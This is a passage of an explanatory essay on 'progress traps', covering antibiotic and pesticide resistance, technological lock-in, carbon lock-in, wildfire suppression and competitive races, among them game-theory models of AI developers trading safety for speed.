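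In the forecast, deaths caused by resistance rise to 1.91 million a year in 2050 and total 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050. Deaths associated with resistance rise to 8.22 million a year in 2050. An ageing and growing population accounts for most of the rise. With the age mix held constant, the death rate is forecast to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. The unadjusted rate also fell, from 19.8 in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021.

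Naghavi and colleagues also split the change in deaths with resistant infections between 1990 and 2019 into its causes. Population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million deaths a year. A lower death rate from sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, removed 3.1 million. The growing share of bacteria that resist drugs added 675,000. Antibiotics did lose some of their effect, but other improvements in health more than made up for the loss, though unevenly across age groups. Deaths due to resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over.

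Much of this rests on modelling, because many countries have little data. The modelled figures may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports that a study that tracked 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries attributed a much larger share of deaths from serious infections in hospital to resistance than earlier modelling had implied. Even rich countries struggle to measure the trend. In October 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the American toll at 50,800 deaths a year; its 2019 report gave 35,000. The CDC says its new totals cannot be compared with earlier ones, as Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million* notes, although PhillyVoice's *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026) calls the change a steep increase. More than 11,000 of the 50,800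 deaths come from *C. diff*, a gut infection that antibiotic use encourages but that is not usually resistant itself.

Surveillance measures the supporting condition more directly than death counts do. The *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) from the World Health Organization (WHO) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that one in six of those in 2023 was resistant, and one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40 per cent of the combinations of bacterium and antibiotic that WHO tracked, typically by 5 to 15 per cent a year. For some drugs resistance is well above the average, and more than 55 per cent of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of bloodstream infections, is now resistant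 to the standard first-choice drugs.

Nearly half of all countries reported no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked systems to produce reliable figures. Laboratories also tend to test patients who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed, which can make resistance look more common than it is. These problems less easily explain the rising trend, although better testing in badly affected countries could account for part of it.

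### Why new antibiotics are slow to arrive

Surgery, cancer treatment and organ transplants all depend on antibiotics, so giving them up is hardly an option. A steady supply of new ones would help, but a new antibiotic stays effective longest if it is used as little as possible. Hospitals therefore hold a good one in reserve for patients who have not responded to older drugs. The company that spent years developing it then sells very little, and its patent may have expired by the time resistance to older drugs makes it widely necessary.

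According to Skinner's CIDRAP commentary, venture funds put about $26 billion into biotechnology companies in 2024, but only about $150 million of that, or 0.6 per cent, went to companies developing antibacterial drugs. Iterum Therapeutics won US approval for a new oral antibiotic, but seven months after the launch it announced that it was winding down. Skinner has an interest in more public funding for the field, but a string of similar failures supports his account of the market.

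A US law of 2012 offered new antibiotics five more years without generic competition. This did little, because a longer monopoly is worth little on a drug that sells poorly. The European Union's pharmaceutical reform, which the European Parliament approved on 25 November 2026, instead offers a voucher to companies that develop a priority antibiotic. A company can use the voucher to extend its monopoly on a different medicine, or sell the voucher to another company that will use it that way. ABC Color's *El PE aprueba hasta doce años de exclusividad de las patentes* (2026) reports that the extension lasts one year. An extra year could be worth a great deal on a best-selling drug, and health systems will pay for it because cheaper copies will arrive a year later.

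The voucher rewards invention but does nothing to keep an antibiotic on the market afterwards, so the reform adds a subscription. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) describes this as payment for availability, wholly or partly independent of the amount sold. England has used this approach since 2022, paying fixed fees of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics. A subscription removes the company's incentive to push sales, which speed up resistance. But England buys only a small share of the world's medicines, and EU countries can choose whether to join the European version. In the United States, a bill introduced in February 2026 would change how the federal government pays for antimicrobial drugs. A separate proposal, described in CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*, would have the National Institutes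 of Health help with clinical trials.

### Insects and weeds

Farmers select for resistant pests in the same way. A few insects in a field can break down a poison or have a nerve protein that it no longer binds to. They survive the spray and breed with one another. Houseflies in Europe were surviving DDT by 1947, a few years after its first wide use, and researchers have since recorded resistance to at least one pesticide in about 600 species of insects and mites. Each pest species usually has to evolve resistance separately, because insects do not pass it to other species on plasmids as bacteria do. This slows the process, but many insects have several generations in a season.

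Weeds have also evolved resistance, though they usually have only one generation a year. In 1996 American farmers began to plant soybeans engineered to survive glyphosate, a herbicide that kills most plants. They could spray a whole field without harming the crop, and many gave up ploughing and other herbicides because the new method was cheaper. Within about a decade, some Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, was surviving the spray in Georgia. Some of these plants carry more than a hundred copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so they make more of the enzyme than the herbicide can disable. Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides, and some Palmer amaranth has since become resistant to those.

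Cotton that makes its own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), shows that people can manage pests' susceptibility as a stock. American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge. The few resistant moths then mostly mate with susceptible ones from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene and die on the Bt plants. In Arizona the pink bollworm stayed susceptible for more than a decade, and a campaign that also released sterile moths eventually cleared it from American cotton. Indian farmers planted few refuges, and pink bollworms there became resistant even to cotton with two Bt toxins. Each farmer gives up part of a crop for the refuge to protect a benefit that all of them share, so refuges depend heavily on enforcement.

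### Indonesia's cut in pesticide use

By the mid-1980s Indonesia was paying up to four-fifths of the price of its farmers' pesticides, but its worst rice pest, the brown planthopper, was becoming a bigger problem. The insecticides killed spiders and other predators, while many planthopper eggs survived inside the rice stems and hatched into fields with few predators left. Spraying therefore weakened two things that pest control depended on, the planthoppers' susceptibility to insecticides and the predators that had kept their numbers down at no cost.

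In November 1986, after a serious outbreak, President Suharto banned 57 insecticides from rice fields. His government ended the subsidy by 1989, saving over $100 million a year, and began training farmers to inspect their fields and spray only when they had to. Pesticide use on rice fell by more than half between 1987 and 1990. National yields rose from about 4.0 tonnes a hectare in 1986 to about 4.3 in 1990, and the total harvest grew by about 14 per cent, partly because farmers planted more land.

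These figures show that much of the spraying had been unnecessary, but not that spraying less produced more rice, because better seed and fertiliser were raising yields anyway. The ban and the end of the subsidy probably mattered more than the training. *Sending Farmers Back to School* (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, 2004) followed Indonesian farm households from 1991 to 1999 and found no significant effect of the field schools on yields or pesticide use.

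The gains did not last after national support for the programme ended in 1999. In *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, Craig Thorburn (2015) describes how pesticide companies then marketed aggressively in the villages while government policy wavered. Planthopper outbreaks returned, with severe ones in Java around 2010. Farmers had been able to escape the problem quickly because spiders can recolonise a field within a season or two, but it came back just as quickly once they resumed spraying.

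### How far the trap can be loosened

Antibiotics have saved far more lives than have been lost to resistance. GARDP's *AMR is BIG. Our response is BIGGER* (2026) credits them with adding 23 years to average life expectancy over the past century. That is probably too high. GARDP develops antibiotics, which gives it an interest in a high estimate, and US deaths from infectious disease had already fallen from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 283 in 1937, before penicillin was available. The death rate then fell much faster in percentage terms, to 75 by 1952, and antibiotics deserve a good part of the credit. In the benefit formula, the supporting condition has fallen, but the product is still large.

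Using fewer antibiotics in people would probably reduce deaths from resistance only modestly. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares use and resistance across 114 countries and estimates that 10 per cent less use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year. That is about 3 per cent of the global total and 0.5 per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease. Comparisons between countries can't establish cause, and the estimate leaves out the benefit of keeping the drugs effective for longer. But it is consistent with the slow recovery in the earlier example. England recorded 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in 2025 although its health service was using fewer antibiotics, according to Qazinform's *Patients still at risk as antibiotic resistance plans fall short*.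 In poor countries, where many people die because they cannot get antibiotics, a general cut could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

Farm use is easier to give up, because much of it only made healthy animals grow faster. Sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by about half in 25 European countries between 2011 and 2022, and by more than 70 per cent in the Netherlands from 2009. Danish farmers produced nearly 50 per cent more pigs in 2008 than in 1992, using half as much antibiotic per kilogram of meat. Resistance sometimes fell quickly too. After Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, the share of *Enterococcus faecium* from chickens that was resistant to it fell from 73 per cent to 6 per cent in five years. In pigs, the share barely changed until farmers also cut back on tylosin, because one plasmid carried resistance to both drugs.

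China stopped using colistin as a growth promoter in 2017, and the share of people carrying *E. coli* with the colistin-resistance gene *mcr-1* fell from about 14 per cent in 2016 to 6 per cent in 2019. This is the best sign that cutting farm use can restore a drug's value for people, at least where farms were the main source of the resistance. Such cuts will do much less against strains that spread between hospital patients.

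AI has made candidate drugs easier to find. In August 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by James Collins used generative AI to propose more than 36 million compounds, then made and tested a small selection. One worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea in mice, and another against skin infections with MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Two months later Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University reported enterololin, which attacks a narrow family of gut bacteria and spares most others. They found it by ordinary screening, but an AI model predicted how it works, which helped them establish the mechanism in about six months rather than the usual two years.

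A drug that works in mice still needs years of human trials before doctors can prescribe it, and a cheaper search does not create paying customers. Iterum failed even though its drug had already been approved. New drugs also select for resistance, just as old ones do. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe resistance as an arms race with no stable end point, in which each new drug prompts the next round. AI could make that race much easier to sustain if it lowers costs enough, and narrow drugs such as enterololin should cause less resistance in bacteria they don't target. But patients would come to depend on a continuous supply of new drugs.

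Preventing infections avoids this dependence, because a vaccine or clean water removes the need for the drug. Deaths of young children with drug-resistant pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia, fell from 801,000 in 1990 to 176,000 in 2021 as vaccination and sanitation spread. Naghavi and colleagues also forecast that raising the care of severe infections and access to antibiotics towards the standard of the best health systems would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. A regular supply of new drugs aimed at Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11.1 million. The first figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance, so the comparison overstates the advantage of better care. Wider access also means that more people take antibiotics, which increases selection for resistance unless prevention reduces infections by at least as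 much.

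## Late warnings and lock-in: why harm is noticed late and is costly to undo

In the earlier example of a resistant strain, doctors would notice little for four rounds of treatment, but the drug would be nearly useless by the eighth. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that technologies in general are easy to change while they are new, but that people cannot predict their effects until they are widely used. By the time the effects of a technology are clear, firms, workers and cities have organized themselves around it, so it is harder to change. Policy researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

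Late warnings and lock-in would each be easier to deal with alone. If people notice harm late but can drop the technology at once, they can at least stop adding to the damage. If they notice the harm early, they can avoid widely adopting a technology that would be hard to drop.

### What hides the harm

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that often appears more than 30 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but because of this delay, about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma there in the 2010s.

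Growth makes a delay more dangerous. Suppose that use of a product doubles every five years and its harm takes 20 years to appear. Total use grows sixteenfold during the delay, so the harm that people can see at any moment comes from only a sixteenth of the exposure so far. The other fifteen-sixteenths will follow even if everyone stops that day. (The hidden share is 1 − 2^(−L/T), where L is the delay and T the doubling time.)

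People who monitor their surroundings carefully can still miss harm they cause far away. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues argue that physical exposure to damage used to put strong pressure on people to change their behaviour, and that global trade weakens this pressure. A town that imports its steel and clothing may find its own river getting cleaner while the factories that supply it pollute rivers elsewhere. The town's measurements are correct, but they no longer cover most of the damage its residents cause.

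Sometimes harm is noticed late because nobody has measured it. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues list chemical pollution as a trap partly because researchers have poorly assessed the long-term effects of pollutants and their mixtures. The number of possible mixtures makes this hard to fix. Testing 100 substances one at a time takes 100 tests, but testing every pair takes another 4,950.

People also judge a change against what they remember. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. If a stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year, someone who works for 30 years sees it fall by 45 per cent. After three such careers in a row it has fallen by 84 per cent, though no one has seen a loss that large. When Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers in the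 Gulf of California for a 2005 paper, the oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

### What makes leaving expensive

The simplest form of lock-in comes from equipment already paid for. An old machine stays in use as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. This lock-in ends when the machine wears out, unless its parts have to fit one another.

In *Path dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives railway track as an example. The engineer George Stephenson built his early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked on a coal tramway of that width. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but more than half of the world's railways have the same gauge. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to match what is already there. Many engineers would now choose a wider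 gauge but do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Spain's different gauge has become more inconvenient as its trade with the rest of Europe has increased, but estimates of about $5 billion for conversion have deterred the country from changing it.

Organised interests can preserve equipment that would otherwise be worth replacing. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The change came only after the government nationalised both industries.

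Even after governments dismantle nuclear weapons, physicists still know how to build them, so someone has to keep enforcing the decision to give them up. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues expect cheap digital storage to make knowledge of inventions even harder to lose.

### How a market can settle on the worse technology

Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn, costs fall and compatible products appear. Economists call this increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that increasing returns can lead sensible buyers to a poor result. In his example, which Puffert reproduces, technology A is better at first but technology B improves faster.

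| People already using the technology | Payoff to the next user of A | Payoff to the next user of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. Every later buyer does the same, because A keeps improving while B, which nobody uses, still offers 4. If payoffs rise after every ten users, the first 100 people get a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

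A small subsidy at the start could prevent this. Paying the first ten users of B 6 each and the next ten 3 each would cost 90 in total. B would then match an unused A, and any slight further advantage would tip the market towards B. Once 90 people have chosen A, bringing B level means subsidising 50 people, at a cost of 450. If payoffs keep rising at the same rates, the next 100 users would get more in total from A (2,350) than from B (1,750). The total from B would overtake the total from A only after another 160 people had joined, so a government that realised its mistake at this point might reasonably decide to keep A.

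Chance can also decide which technology wins. Arthur's earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), models buyers who arrive in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B. With Puffert's payoffs for this version, a technology that gets more than 20 users ahead becomes the better choice for everyone, including those who preferred its rival. This is like tossing a coin until heads or tails leads by 21, which takes 441 tosses on average. Arthur proved that one technology will eventually take over, but nobody can know in advance which one. If popularity instead raises costs, as it does for hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market.

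The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that real buyers and sellers can look ahead, so a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a report that typists are 35 per cent faster on the rival Dvorak layout, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments. The studies they trusted found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, too little to justify the cost of retraining. In video recorders, VHS beat Betamax partly because its early tapes could hold a whole American football game.

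Puffert, who has argued against Liebowitz and Margolis, still accepts that QWERTY is not worth replacing and that Betamax was not the better system. Few cases remain of an inferior standard that was both lasting and costly. The coal wagons are among the strongest, though another historian has defended them as efficient for small deliveries. Arthur's result is therefore better evidence that such lock-in can happen than that it is common. But the critics' remedy depends on someone being able to profit from the better technology. It works less well for pollution, because a company that sells cleaner power cannot charge everyone who benefits from the cleaner air.

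### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels have all of these features. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) uses the term "carbon lock-in" for the way fuel-burning equipment and the institutions around it sustain each other. In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising way to power a car, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap, since it was a hazardous by-product of making kerosene. Once petrol cars were ahead, mass production lowered their price, makers learnt from experience and buyers grew more confident. Roads and filling stations then made each car more useful. Seto (2016) adds people's habits as a source of inertia.

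Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent rather than permanent. His account is a narrative and doesn't measure lock-in. In 2000 solar power faced a simpler obstacle than lock-in, because it cost far more than coal. His stronger evidence concerns energy that people could have saved at a profit. In 1980 a British government study found cost-effective ways to reduce the country's energy use per unit of output by 20 per cent. Ten years later, after people had made those savings, another study found ways to save a further 20 per cent.

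The equipment itself is easier to measure. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and other fuel-burning equipment would emit over the rest of their lives. For example, a coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year and has 30 years left commits the world to 150 million tonnes. Equipment that existed in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes, and proposed power plants would add 188 billion. The world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have an even or somewhat better chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. These estimates assume that owners run their equipment for as long as they have in the past. With different lifetimes and operating hours, the estimate for proposed plants ranges from 37 to 427 billion tonnes.

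By 2024 electricity from a new large solar farm cost about 90 per cent less than in 2010. The price of battery storage had fallen by a similar proportion, and batteries help with solar power's main weakness by storing the midday surplus for the evening. Germany and other countries had paid early buyers to choose solar power when it was expensive, much as the subsidy does for B in Arthur's example. Manufacturers, above all in China, then cut costs as they produced more, so the increasing returns that once favoured fossil fuels now also favour their competitors.

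This has affected plans for new plants most. Eco-Business' *Nearly 60 countries have ‘dramatically’ cut plans to build coal plants* reports that Turkey, Vietnam and Japan each plan only about 2 per cent of the coal capacity they planned a decade earlier, although many of the countries on its list never planned much. Global Energy Monitor's *New coal drops to lowest level in two decades* describes a surge of coal construction in China in 2024 and a record number of proposals in India.

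Existing coal plants are harder to displace than planned ones, because a new solar farm has to cover its full cost, while a coal plant that its owner has already paid for only has to cover its fuel and upkeep. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. But much of that fall comes from a 1.9 per cent drop in oil emissions, which the researchers consider a likely short-term response to the Iran conflict, and coal emissions are set to rise by 0.6 per cent. The world can emit only 150 billion more tonnes before warming reaches 1.5 °C, less than four years of total emissions at the current rate. Staying within that limit would require owners to close much of their equipment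 decades early, so cheap solar power has weakened carbon lock-in too late to meet this target.

### Fires that firefighters make worse

Firefighting can be a progress trap in the strict sense, because its success gradually removes a condition it depends on, a forest with little to burn. In many dry forests of western North America, frequent small fires used to burn up dead wood and young trees. From 1935, the US Forest Service aimed to put out every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. This protected timber and homes, but it left fuel in the forest that made later fires hotter and harder to stop.

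*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) examines a second, immediate effect of firefighting. Crews can put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that still burn are mostly severe. The researchers compare this to the overuse of antibiotics. Because almost no landscape is free of firefighting, they simulated fires with and without it.

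Each run of the model started 1,000 fires on random days in a 150-day season, with random wind and moisture. The researchers simulated every fire under five policies. One had no firefighting. In three others, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour and then fought any fires that escaped, always with more success against milder fires. The fifth, "progressive suppression", let mild fires spread and concentrated on more intense ones, up to the intensity at which crews could do nothing. The researchers did 40 runs at each of 25 levels of dryness, or 5 million simulated fires, and did the same for 25 levels of fuel. Each set of 25 levels represented 240 years of change.

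Under the most aggressive firefighting policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than double the share with no firefighting. Average severity rose as much as it would have from 102 years of drying caused by climate change. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent with no firefighting. The policies also changed how quickly burned area grew.

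**Years for the burned area to double**

| Policy | As the climate dries | As fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No firefighting | 39 | 94 |
| Most aggressive | 14 | 19 |
| Progressive | 44 | 133 |

Aggressive firefighting still reduced the total area burned, although that area started lower and grew faster. The figure of 102 years comes from a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions, and slower warming would take longer to have the same effect. The model realistically concentrates damage in a few fires, since the largest 1 per cent of American fires account for 98 per cent of the burned area. But no fire in the model affects later ones. Kreider and colleagues varied the amount of fuel without simulating how earlier firefighting let it build up, so their results leave out this older and better-known half of the problem.

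*Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* describes a separate model that includes the effect of earlier fires. In the model, letting more fires burn in mild years gave crews more chances to stop fires in bad years, because they could fight them where an earlier fire had left little fuel.

This suggests that people can partly restore the supporting condition, but lock-in makes doing so difficult. People have built homes in forests that burn easily, and they expect crews to put out every fire. Kreider and colleagues add that the public mostly experiences the worst fires, which makes the value of mild ones harder to see. Letting mild fires burn would also bring light smoke more often, and a fire that looks safe may still escape.

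### The cost of controlling too early

Restricting technologies sooner can prevent harm that would otherwise be noticed late, but it can also block benefits that nobody can yet see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, while the drug caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries. Similar caution can also lead to deaths. When the FDA approved the heart drug timolol for survivors of heart attacks in 1981, it estimated that the drug could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics pointed out that European doctors had been using related drugs for years. The harm from caution is often harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. Doctors could identify the children whom thalidomide had harmed, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if timolol had arrived sooner.

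In Arthur's example, B is the worse choice until 30 people use it, so a regulator who compared the two technologies early would probably reject the better one. Solar power, like B, once looked like the worse choice. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, so a premature ban may itself create lock-in by leaving people dependent on the older technology.

Under the strictest version of the precautionary principle, developers must prove that an invention will cause no harm before anyone may use it. Collingridge's dilemma makes that nearly impossible, because many effects appear only once an invention is widely used. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

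Collingridge wanted to keep mistakes small and easy to correct. He argued that societies should introduce technologies in small steps, choose designs that people could alter, and avoid those that needed large, long-lived investments before anyone knew how well they worked. This approach suits a pesticide, which a farmer can stop using next season, better than a power station built to last 40 years. It also means giving up some of the benefits of a common standard. A country that let every railway try its own gauge would learn more about gauges, but it would have to reload freight wherever lines of different gauges met.

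## Competition: why people who see the danger go ahead

People can recognise a danger early, while stopping would still be easy, and go ahead anyway because they expect a rival to do so. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Platt counted it among his social traps.

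Suppose two companies are developing the same risky technology, and finishing first is worth 100. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning. A company that hurries while its rival is careful wins nine times out of ten. But each company that hurries adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

**Average payoff to a company (invented numbers)**

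| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 8 |
| Company hurries | 72 | 30 |

A company that hurries against a careful rival gets 0.8 × 90 = 72. If both hurry, they avoid disaster only 60 per cent of the time, and each gets 0.6 × 50 = 30. Both companies know this, but each still hurries, because it gets 72 instead of 50 if its rival is careful and 30 instead of 8 if its rival hurries. They end up with 30 each when they could have had 50.

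Self-interest stops the companies from hurrying only if the danger is very large. Here, being careful becomes the better choice only when each company's haste adds more than 44 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Just below that point, both companies still hurry, and the chance of disaster is about 88 per cent.

People who play the game repeatedly sometimes end up cooperating. At Platt's institute, student volunteers played thousands of such games for real money. Pairs generally settled into either steady cooperation or steady conflict, and the outcome seemed to depend on the first few rounds.

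### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

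A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose e = 1 and two teams both know that the leader's ability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.1. With full precautions, the leader would score only 0.5, and the rival could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. The rival gets nothing from losing, so it will accept almost any risk to win. The leader is secure only once it has cut its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1, a score the rival can match only by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

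If e is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. To catch up, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If the rival lets the leader win, it has an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. The two options are equally good for the rival, so it has no reason to compete. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

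The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to all possible abilities when µ = 2. A larger µ means ability matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

**Chance of disaster when µ = 2**

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
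| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely here, mainly because the leader tends to have a closer rival. The average gap in ability between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 2 it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Shared interests always lower the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

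Their most surprising result is that knowledge of the teams' abilities makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both risk losing all future profits whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

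The two models give different results because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. In the later model, firms can keep adjusting. Each can also see the other holding back, and is discouraged from speeding up because the other might respond. AI developers do respond to one another's releases, so the later model seems the better guide on this point.

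Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study when risk is low, and restraint is the only one when risk is high. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm can do better by changing course alone. At intermediate risk both equilibria are possible, so two firms might race simply because each expects the other to.

One company's restraint may achieve little in such a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers, each of which gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Without a common rule, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If only one developer follows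 the rule, its rivals slow down, but not to the pace the rule sets.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to race. So the figures can't show how much competition speeds up real companies. The point about a single cautious company depends less on these figures, though Gan notes that rivals' responses vary with how the prize is divided.

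*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

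Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would. A player's general attitude to risk didn't matter either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had already done so and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the results need repeating. In the experiment, a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

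### The nuclear arms race

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets set off a thermonuclear device within a year. Each advance gave one country a lead until the other caught up, and then both faced more destructive weapons than before. In 1964 Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had both advised American presidents on science, wrote that the two countries were gaining military power while losing national security.

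The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. Most of these warheads added very little to the damage either country could do. Pentagon analysts estimated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads could destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number would hardly raise that share. But neither government could safely disarm alone, because its rival would still have thousands of bombs. In 1973, Platt contrasted 25 years of locked-in hostility between the United States and Russia with the locked-in cooperation between the United States and Canada.

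Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that the weapons served their purpose, since the two superpowers never went to war with each other, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba. Fear of retaliation probably contributed to this. But we have no history without the bomb to compare with ours, and the memory of the Second World War may also have restrained governments. The argument also supports only a force large enough to survive an attack and strike back, and both sides built much more than that.

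### Commercial pressure in 2025 and 2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The analyst Avivah Litan says in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that such entrepreneurs keep working on the technology "because of competitive pressures".

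Those pressures grew with the money involved. In early 2025 Anthropic was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while rivals rushed out their own models, according to a press profile copied on Readwise. The company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

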